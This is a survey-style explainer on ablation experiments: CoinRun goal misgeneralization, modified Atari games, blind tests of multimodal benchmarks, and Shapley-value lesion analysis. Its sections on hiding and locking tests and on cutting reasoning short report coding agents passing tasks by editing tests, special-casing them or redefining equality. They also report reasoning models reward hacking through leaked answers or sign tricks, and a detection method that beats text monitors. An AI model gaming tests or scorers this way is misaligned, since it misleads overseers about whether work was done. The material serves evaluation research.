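For trained agents, the best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that goes for the coin and an agent that just runs right earn the same reward on these levels, so the training score can't be used to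 distinguish them.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. If it had stumbled about or died, the moved coin might only have confused it. They therefore counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin. They call the second kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

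An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. To measure this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, but still missed it frequently. A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), gives exact rates for a similar experiment. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The researchers thought the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava might explain the entire difference of 3.63 percentage points. Without the baseline, the 59% rate would look like partial success at finding coins.

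Instead of seeking the coin, the agent might have been running right or heading for the end wall, where the coin used to be. To distinguish between these two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time.

PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the part that chose the actions had learned to go right. Other researchers have edited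 a CoinRun model directly to investigate which units inside the network carry such dependences.

Retraining showed that this kind of agent can learn to collect moved coins. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents did far better at collecting moved coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, always in the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

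When two features always occur together and removing either would leave the agent nothing to aim at, the experimenter can separate them and see which one the agent follows. In another version of the maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could go to either a yellow gem or a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

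### The Pong opponent and easier Atari games

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained to play Atari games using readable decision rules. In Pong, the rules relied on the height of the opponent's paddle. This worked because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The ball itself flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

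To test whether ordinary neural-network agents used the same cue, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and the agents' scores collapsed. In a second variation, the "lazy enemy", the opponent stood still after returning the ball until the agent had hit it back. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, had shown the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought the agents were playing normally.

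Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, built 50 such variations of 16 games. The games' source code is not public, so they changed values in the running game's memory. They had to find the right values. Pong, for example, stores the opponent's position twice, and overwriting one of the copies has no effect. They tested PPO agents on the original game and on the variation, and trained new agents on the variation. At least three people per game practised on the original and played both versions.

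| Game and change | PPO, original | Same agents, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
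| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Pong is the clearest case. The new agents scored 18.1 in the changed game, so the same algorithm can solve it. People played about equally badly in both versions, so the change did not make the game harder for them. The original agents must have depended on something that was missing from the version with the lazy enemy.

In Boxing, human players also did worse, and the agents may have been boxing well with two arms. The change removed an arm that any sound method would use. The new agents' score shows that one-armed boxing is possible, but not that two-armed boxing was a trick.

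Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey at the top. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, people reached the joey safely and scored far more. The PPO agents scored nothing, as did agents trained on the easier version. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents never experienced a reward for reaching the joey. They had earned their points another way, and the change removed that source. The zero score therefore shows that the agents had not learned the whole game, but not that they exploited a flaw in it.

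### Making the game easier, and the people who played it

A lower score on a harder version of a game is weak evidence of a flawed strategy, because a sound player would also score lower. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore focused on changes that should not lower people's scores. They tested six kinds of pixel-based agent on 17 games. On lazy-enemy Pong, five of the six fell to between −13 and −18 (PPO went from 18 to −15). The sixth, IMPALA, which uses a larger network, fell only from 9 to 6. Reliance on the opponent is therefore common among these agents, but Pong does not require it.

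They measured change relative to random play, where M is a player's score and R the score of random play on the same version:

change = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

A value of −100% means the player has lost all its advantage over random play. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of this advantage on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The other algorithms did worse.

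The human comparison used 128 or 134 people recruited online (the paper gives both numbers), who were not selected for gaming skill. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. On the changed version, average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though by much less than any agent's.

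The order of play slightly weakens this comparison. All participants played the changed version last, after about half an hour of the game, so part of the improvement may be practice. Half of them could have played the changed version first to control for this. Some variations are also doubtful as simplifications. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, in return for larger rewards, and the Seaquest variation removes the enemies, which agents shoot to earn points. PPO's fall from 1,836 to 0 on Seaquest is open to the same objection as the zero in Kangaroo. These objections don't apply to Pong, where the retrained agents had already shown that the changed game was playable.

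### When the scene is merely strange

A collapse can also mislead because the changed scene looks unlike anything in training. A neural network can fail on an unfamiliar picture even if it never relied on the missing feature. A matched change tests for this, as in Blüml and colleagues' results for Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of coloured blocks. Painting all the blocks red changed a large part of the screen, but PPO scored 413, against 391 on the original. Painting only the paddle and ball red changed far fewer pixels, yet the score fell to 4. Unfamiliar colours in general did not lower the agent's score, so the loss comes from the look of the two objects it has to follow.

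Even so, the pair does not show why the agent lost them. The PPO agent sees the game in greyscale, so repainting appears to it as a change in brightness, and a red ball might be fainter to the agent than to a person. Training a new agent on the repainted game would show whether the ball is still visible enough to play. The results also differ between agents. i-DQN, another of the six, fell from 259 to 103 with red blocks and to 8 with a red paddle and ball. Both changes lowered its score, so the comparison has to be between 103 and 8.

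Changing a feature by different amounts can also help show what an agent depends on. In Space Invaders, a one-pixel sideways shift of the player's shields is hard for a person to notice. DQN, the oldest of the algorithms, scored 4,173 on the original game, 1,314 with a one-pixel shift and 475 with a three-pixel shift. PPO scored 1,406, 1,533 and 1,158 in the same three conditions. DQN's scores vary a great deal from run to run, but a loss that grows with the shift fits a dependence on exact positions better than a general failure on anything new.

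For lazy-enemy Pong, a suitable matched change would make the opponent move oddly only while the ball is travelling away from the agent. The screen would look just as unfamiliar, but the opponent's paddle would still track the ball when the agent needs it to.

### Hiding and locking the tests

Automated tests, small programs that run code and check the result, often determine whether a language-model coding agent's work counts as a success. If the agent can read the tests, it can write code that passes them without doing the task. If it can edit the tests, it can make them pass without writing such code. The tests are a feature of the environment that an experimenter can remove.

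In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, and to stop and report a faulty test. A correct program fails the altered tests, so an agent's *cheating rate* is the share of these tasks it passes. On SWE-bench, the more realistic of the two benchmarks, they checked that both the known correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong expected answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests.

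They then compared three levels of access on these tasks and on the unaltered originals:

- With full access, agents could read and edit the tests, as in the main experiment.
- With read-only access, agents could look at the tests, and the scorer undid any edits.
- With hidden tests, agents saw nothing of them.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that success and stopped them from gaining anything by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing. Agents could still write code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer, or redefine "equals" so that a comparison always succeeds. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, so they had more ways left to cheat.

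When the tests were hidden, the few remaining passes mostly did not come from cheating. The agents seemed to have written code general enough to handle unexpected tests. The rule that any pass is a cheat is therefore reliable only when the agent can see the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how many times agents could submit a solution. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions with feedback instead of a single submission raised success on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Feedback on a failed test helps an agent find mistakes in an honest solution, but an agent that is cheating can also use it to work out which result to fake.

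Hiding tests also removes legitimate help, so the resulting drop in success does not measure how much agents had been cheating. Tests show the names and formats that the rest of the software uses, and let an honest agent check its work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a paired design to separate this help from the effect of the code that agents build on. Agents carried out a series of requests on software, building either on code an agent had written for the earlier requests or on code people had written. In one run the tests for earlier requests stayed visible, and in the other all tests were hidden. Visible tests helped equally with both kinds of code, by guarding against breakage and by revealing names and conventions.

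The pairing also helped when the computing set-up accidentally differed between the two runs for two of the models. A change in raw success could have come from the set-up or the tests, but both foundations used the same set-up within each run, so the difference between them could still be compared across runs.

A simpler check is to hide some of the tests from the agent. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the researchers made up to three tests per problem visible and hid the rest. They note that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of cheating, since an honest mistake gives the same result. They had a monitor examine each solution along with both sets of tests. They calculated the cheating rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would appear never to cheat.

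Hidden tests can also be too weak to catch wrong code. SWE-bench hides its tests from agents, which stopped them from copying answers. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had passed the original ones, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

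An agent can also respond to tests it has never seen. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists three behaviours in software tasks that differ in what an experimenter would have to remove to stop them. An agent that edits the tests or their expected outputs needs write access, so locking the tests stops it. An agent that shapes its code around the visible tests needs to read them, so hiding them stops it. An agent that reasons about how the benchmark grades its work, including tests it assumes are hidden, needs neither kind of access. Removing the test files does not stop this third behaviour, and a low cheating rate after the removal does not rule it out.

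## Removing inputs and reasoning steps

A blind test removes information that the task should require, such as the picture in a question about a picture, whereas hiding a benchmark's tests removes information that an honest agent doesn't need. If the system still succeeds on a blind test, its answers come from the wording of the question, a regularity in the dataset, or facts it already knew. Similarly, if a language model can give the right answer before it writes out its reasoning steps, the answer does not depend on those steps.

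### How to run a blind test

1. Pick one input channel and remove it from the finished system, leaving everything else alone. The experimenter can blank the channel (a plain grey picture, or none), shuffle it (each question gets another question's picture) or mask only the part that should hold the answer. These can give different scores, because a system may react badly to a blank it has never met.
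2. Compare the result with the intact score.
3. Compare it with chance, and with the score for always giving the commonest answer.
4. Train a new system on the reduced input and test it on the reduced input.

Step 1 shows whether this system needs the channel, and step 4, a retraining ablation, shows whether the task does.

Dividing the blind score by the intact score is misleading when guessing already earns points. Suppose a model gets 60% on two-option questions with the pictures and 50% without. The ratio is 0.83, yet the blind model is only guessing. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, therefore subtract the chance score c from both:

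retention = (blind score − c) / (score with images − c)

In the example, this gives 0. Two benchmarks tested on a small model had almost the same raw ratio, 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the pictures matter far more in BLINK.

A blind score can also fall below chance. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave models five-option medical questions without the images. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, against 20% for guessing, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but the score then no longer measures what the model could have guessed, so refusals need to be counted separately.

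### Questions about houses nobody looked at

In embodied question answering, an agent placed in a simulated house must find an object to answer a question about it, such as "What color is the car?" *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested methods that never saw the house. One gave whichever answer was most common for the same question in the training data. It got 48.45% right, while agents that explored the house got between 38.74% and 44.32% when they started 50 steps from the object. Only agents that started ten steps away did better, with 53.58% at best. Giving the most common answer regardless of the question got 17.15%. The per-question method beat this because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, often with answers skewed toward one option.

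A later paper, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), argues that the real agents' answers are more credible because these agents often get close to the object, while the blind method navigates no better than chance. But getting close shows only that an agent could have seen the answer.

In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested one small vision-language model on a fixed set of 800 multiple-choice questions, varying only what the model received before answering.

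| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 33.0% |
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and the label of the target room | 45.4% |
| Images the agent gathered by exploring | 45.5% |
| Images from a replay of the correct route | 57.4% |

The exploring agent reached its target in none of 200 episodes. It travelled about one metre on average, and 172 episodes ended because it got stuck. Its answer score alone would have suggested a mediocre agent that was finding some of what it needed. The replay shows that the route held useful evidence the agent never collected.

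The images affected the model's answers, even though its overall scores of 45.4% and 45.5% were nearly identical. Compared with the blind test, having its own images lowered its score from 57.5% to 40.7% on questions about whether an object existed, and raised it from 36.3% to 61.8% on questions about whether an object had gone out of view. These effects largely cancelled in the total, so a blind test should report scores by type of question as well as overall.

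Similar care is needed with robots that act on instructions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines robot policies that keep heading for the original object after the instruction changes to name a different one. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence considerably altered the policies' predicted movements, so the words did affect them, though not in the way the instruction required.

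### Benchmarks with the images removed

Models that accept images often score highly on visual benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six such benchmarks, left the prompts unchanged, and tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The models also described the missing images in confident detail, so a fluent description is not evidence that a model received an image. For example, when asked for the licence plate in a photograph that was not supplied, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas number.

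The 70–80% figure is the score without images divided by the score with them, uncorrected for chance. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 correctly without images (44%), against 61.5% with them. The ratio is 0.71, or about 0.57 if chance is 20%. *Mirage* also claims that for every model and benchmark, the blind score exceeded the gain from adding images, but the counts it gives elsewhere include an exception. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA blind and 68.8% with images, a gain of 36.8 points. These figures may come from separate runs, but they make the headline claim look somewhat too strong. The blind scores are still substantial.

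The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without saying so. They suspect that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there. The evidence for this is indirect, but it is worth running both versions, because a test that only asks for guesses can understate how many questions a model answers correctly without the image.

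They also trained a new system on the reduced input, as in step 4. They took a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model could not receive images, the questions themselves must contain a lot of information about the answers.

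Gu and colleagues investigated further where such clues lie, using 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed need the image. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without. They then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. With all four replaced, its score without images dropped to 20%, which is chance level, so it had been relying on the original set of options. With the images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

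They also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpreted as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. The result can also be read more favorably, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the altered questions wrong. GPT-5 must therefore have followed the new image about half the time.

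On other benchmarks, models do much worse without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a run of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, on 522 visual tasks with the images removed. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, and many of the 67 were two-way questions that a guess can get right. Repeating the run is an easy way to separate lucky answers from those the model can reliably give without images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, removing the images cut Gemini-3-Flash's score from 45.15% to 20.43%. No single figure describes how much visual benchmarks depend on vision. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) finds that the accuracy gained from images ranges from 0.012 on one medical benchmark to 0.773 on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents.

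One way to repair a benchmark is to delete every question that some model answered correctly blind, but this would also remove many questions that models guessed by luck. Asadi and colleagues do this with three models and remove about three quarters of each benchmark. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* raises a similar doubt about counting such questions in yes/no and multiple-choice formats. It would be sounder to delete questions that a model gets right blind over many attempts.

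### A shortcut in the answers

VSI-Bench tests models on the layout of rooms shown in videos, and a program generated many of its questions from templates. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them. A model that learns these patterns can score well without using the images or videos.

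An ordinary blind test missed patterns in VSI-Bench because the language model being tested had not yet learned them. Without video, the model got 25.5% on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, about chance. It got 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had already removed questions that models could answer blind, so by this measure the two were equally sound. Brown and colleagues then split each test set into five parts, trained the text-only model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated until they had scored every question. The model gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

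The same procedure can distinguish a flaw in the dataset from a model's prior knowledge. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training the smaller model on other MMMU questions barely changed its score. Success without the images comes mostly from what models already know. Whether that is a fault depends on the benchmark's purpose, but a designer can't fix it by balancing the answers.

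To test whether a multimodal model would learn the patterns in VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues trained one on 10,000 similar questions with their videos. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without, so most of the apparent gain in spatial skill did not require vision. They then used simple rules to remove the 54% of test questions whose answers were easiest to predict from the answer statistics. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so it widened because of which questions they removed.

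A model can also use an image at test time without having learned anything from images in training. Ye and colleagues trained vision-language models on geometry problems in which a grey rectangle replaced every diagram. When tested with real diagrams, the 3-billion-parameter model improved 52% as much as it did with normal training, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved 78% as much. When the researchers removed the diagrams at test, the 3-billion model lost nearly all its improvement. Someone who ran only that last test would have wrongly concluded that training had taught the model to see better.

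### Cutting the reasoning short

Many language models write out a line of reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check how the model got there. Training by reward can produce *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward through a flaw in the scoring or a leak in the question instead of solving the problem. Sometimes the reasoning mentions the trick, and a reader can catch it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, went after cases where it does not. They start from the assumption that exploiting a flaw is usually easier than solving the task, so a cheating model should be able to collect its reward early. Their method, TRACE, works like this on a maths problem:

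1. Let the model write its full reasoning.
2. Keep only the first part of it, say 25%, and force the model to answer at once.
3. Sample five answers and record the share that earn the reward.
4. Repeat for longer and longer parts, plot the pass rate against the fraction kept, and compute the area under the curve.

The numbers in this example are invented. The area is calculated with the trapezoid rule, by adding the pass rates, with the first and last at half weight, and multiplying the sum by the spacing of 0.25.

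| Reasoning kept (illustrative) | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| Solves it early, then rechecks at length | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.775 |

For the leaked answer the sum is 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3.6, and the area is 3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9. Wang and colleagues count a response as hacking if its area exceeds a threshold, which they set to the model's average area before reward training. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the copier, but it would also wrongly flag the model that rechecks its work. They acknowledge this problem, which they call overthinking, and suggest measuring how far training has raised the area on clean questions. In this example, the left end of the curve also identifies the copier, because only the copier passes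 before it has written anything. A model could do the same on a very easy problem, so the deciding check is to remove the suspected leak and see whether the answer changes.

Wang and colleagues built that check into their experiment. They planted flaws in maths and coding tasks and trained models on them until the models earned more reward than others trained without the flaws. In one maths version, they put the correct answer before the question as a hint that looked like a problem number. In another, the scorer accepted any negative number, and some models learned to do the algebra correctly and then add a minus sign to the result. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it failed when they made the hint wrong or fixed the scorer.

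TRACE scored higher on F1 than a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and judged whether it was honest. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 in maths, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE held about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1.

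Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, reran TRACE on a model of the same size. It got an F1 of 0.902 for leaked answers in maths and 0.658 in coding, against 0.622 and 0.384 for a model reading the text. TRACE kept its advantage, with a smaller margin in coding, where they used a different set of tasks. When the prompt openly stated the answer and credited it to a Stanford professor, TRACE scored 0.658 in maths, barely better than the text-reading model's 0.641. TRACE is slow, at about 3.8 seconds per answer. Their own method measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer after each step, needs no scorer, and takes 0.35 seconds.

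*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) also needs no scorer. It checks how early the forced answers match the model's final answer, and this separated honest from hinted runs well on 50 school maths problems. It could miss the minus-sign trick, though, because a model can give a different negative number at every cut and still pass each time.

Wang and colleagues list several conditions under which TRACE fails. On multiple-choice questions a model can often guess, so the written reasoning matters little whether or not anyone planted a flaw. In a coding task, one small model stopped writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut. If the model already cheats before training, the threshold starts too high. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high areas during training would teach models to cheat only at the end of their reasoning, though they did not test this. Reading the text remains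 useful alongside TRACE. Models tended to write out their steps when using the leaked answer took some arithmetic, and a large model reading the text could spot those steps.

They also grouped a model's answers by area and gave the two groups to another language model, which identified the leaked problem number. This result deserves less weight because their prompt had already told the second model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. Finding a flaw that nobody has described would be much harder.

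### When the blind test fails

In the examples so far, the informative result was that a model succeeded without the missing input. Failure without an input does not necessarily show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about remembering long first-person videos, reports that a text-only model scored 23.8% on four-option questions, about chance, and treats gains above that score as evidence that a model uses the video rather than quirks in the dataset.

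Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why this does not follow. They used SNLI, a dataset in which each example pairs two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. A system that sees only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a system that also sees the premise can find the answer there.

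A premise-only test would expose that trick, so they built a version that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only test can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the pair determines the label. With A in the premise, B in the hypothesis means "implies", F means "contradicts" and D means "leaves open". With C or E in the premise, B, F and D stand for different labels. Neither code word predicts the label alone, but a model that sees both can find it without understanding the sentences.

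These are artificial, but SNLI itself has milder cases. A standard language model got 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When given the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had failed with the hypothesis alone. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because people near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

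Garg and colleagues' house questions include a clearer example of a shortcut that a blind test misses. One type of question asks how many rooms the route passed through. In 69 of 116 cases, the number of images given to the model equals the number of rooms, so counting the images scores 59.5%. The blind model scored only 28.4%. The blind test could not reveal this shortcut because removing the images also removed the count.

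Feng and colleagues still call partial-input tests valuable sanity checks, and the objection does not affect positive results from these tests. A high blind score proves that the task has a shortcut, but not that a given system uses it when it has the full input. A low blind score rules out only shortcuts that the tested model could use in the remaining input. Training that model on the reduced input strengthens this evidence, as VSI-Bench showed.

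Detecting shortcuts that need the full input requires a different test, which keeps the input complete and changes only the fact that decides the answer. Ye and colleagues built pairs of pictures of labelled points. They asked the same question about both pictures but moved one point so that the correct answer differed. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly, so giving the same answer to both scores zero. An equivalent test for the room questions would use two routes with the same number of images but different numbers of rooms.

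## Disabling internal parts singly and in combination

Removing one code word at a time could not expose the shortcut that Feng and colleagues had planted, because only the pair carried the answer. Disabling internal parts one at a time can fail in the same way. In the simplest case, a solution scores 100 and has two parts, A and B, that can each do the whole job. Disabling either part alone leaves the score at 100 because the other still works. Judged by these single lesions, neither part contributes anything, but disabling both drops the score to 0.

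If the task needs both parts, adding up the losses from single lesions gives too large a total. When the intact solution scores 100 points, disabling either part loses all 100, so the two losses add up to 200, twice the intact score.

### Sharing out the score

A better method is to start with nothing working, add the parts one by one, and record how much each part raises the score when it arrives. The average over every order in which the parts could arrive is the part's *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. For part i it is

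γ_i = (1/n!) × Σ_R [P(S_i(R) with i added) − P(S_i(R))]

n is the number of parts, R runs over all n! orderings of them, and S_i(R) is the set of parts that come before i in ordering R. As before, P is the performance when only the listed parts work.

The two interchangeable parts can be added in only two orders. If A is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 100 and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, their contributions are reversed. Each part's average contribution is therefore 50.

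A slightly larger case shows how the values are distributed among the parts. A maze robot scores 100 points if it gets out, which requires the neuron driving its wheels and at least one of its two distance sensors.

| Order of arrival | Left sensor adds | Right sensor adds | Wheel neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, wheel | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| left, wheel, right | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| right, left, wheel | 0 | 0 | 100 |
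| right, wheel, left | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| wheel, left, right | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel, right, left | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

Single lesions would have given each sensor 0 and the wheel neuron 100. The Shapley values still put the wheel neuron well ahead, but they also show that the sensors matter. They add up to 100 because the gains in every row add up to 100. Two parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a part that never changes the score gets 0. When a score is the sum of two other scores, a part's value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties.

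### Predicting what damage will do

Eytan Ruppin of Tel-Aviv University and his colleagues evolved neural networks to control simulated agents that foraged for food, and wanted to know which neurons did what. Before researchers applied Shapley values to evolved networks, *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) defined neurons' contributions as values that can be used to predict how the network will perform after any combination of lesions.

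They write each combination as a list m, with a 1 for every working neuron and a 0 for every disabled one. P_m is the measured performance as a fraction of the intact network's. Neuron i has a contribution c_i, and the absolute values of all the contributions sum to 1. Adding up the contributions of the working neurons gives m·c, and a function f turns this sum into a predicted performance. The best c and f minimise the average squared error over all 2^N combinations of N neurons:

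E = (1/2^N) × Σ_m [f(m·c) − P_m]²

The function f accounts for losses that do not simply add up. It can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls when the sum rises. If two parts contribute ½ each, f must already be 1 at ½ when the parts are interchangeable, and still be 0 there when both are needed.

Measuring all 2^N combinations is rarely possible, so the Performance Prediction Algorithm, as they called it, fits c and f to a sample of lesion experiments:

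1. Start with random contributions.
2. Hold c fixed and fit f, by finding the non-decreasing curve that lies closest to the measured points and then smoothing it.
3. Hold f fixed and adjust c. This amounts to training a single artificial neuron with inputs m, weights c and output function f. Rescale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1 again.
4. Return to step 2 until the error stops falling.

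They first tried this on a network of ten neurons, which they had wired by hand to make simpler methods fail. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant, neurons 2 and 3 had to be on together to activate neuron 8, and neuron 10, whose activity counted as the network's performance, fed back into the rest. The training sample held 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, some disabling only a few neurons and others nearly all of them. On a test set of 230 combinations, the predicted and actual performances correlated at 0.9978.

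The simpler methods failed. Single lesions missed the redundant neurons, and correlating each neuron's activity with the network's performance gave a high value to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance. The fitted contributions avoided both mistakes and even detected the slight influence of the feedback from neuron 10.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then analysed three evolved controllers whose workings they already partly understood. Each had a "command neuron" that switched the network between very different modes of behaviour, and that neuron had a high contribution. The first agent had a sensor for its own position and did not need feedback from its motor neurons, whose contributions were near zero. The other two relied on such feedback for their memory, and their motor neurons had high contributions. On 100 test combinations per controller, the correlations between predicted and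 actual performance were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967.

These correlations are impressive but may overstate the method's accuracy a little. The test combinations ranged from no damage to total destruction, and a network with most of its neurons disabled is easy to predict because it does almost nothing. The agreement with what the researchers already knew about the three controllers is at least as good a reason to believe the values.

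They also used the contributions to measure how concentrated a task is in the network. Their index is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its maximum possible value, √((N − 1)/N²). It is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The index was 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47 for the three controllers.

### Why the fitted values gave way to Shapley values

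More than one set of contributions can predict perfectly. In the maze robot, for example, each sensor can have a contribution of x and the wheel neuron a contribution of 1 − 2x. The robot gets out when the contributions of its working parts sum to 1 − x or more, and fails when they sum to 1 − 2x or to 2x. For any x between 0 and ⅓, a suitable f separates the successes from the failures, so the error is zero whether each sensor's contribution is 0.01 or 0.3.

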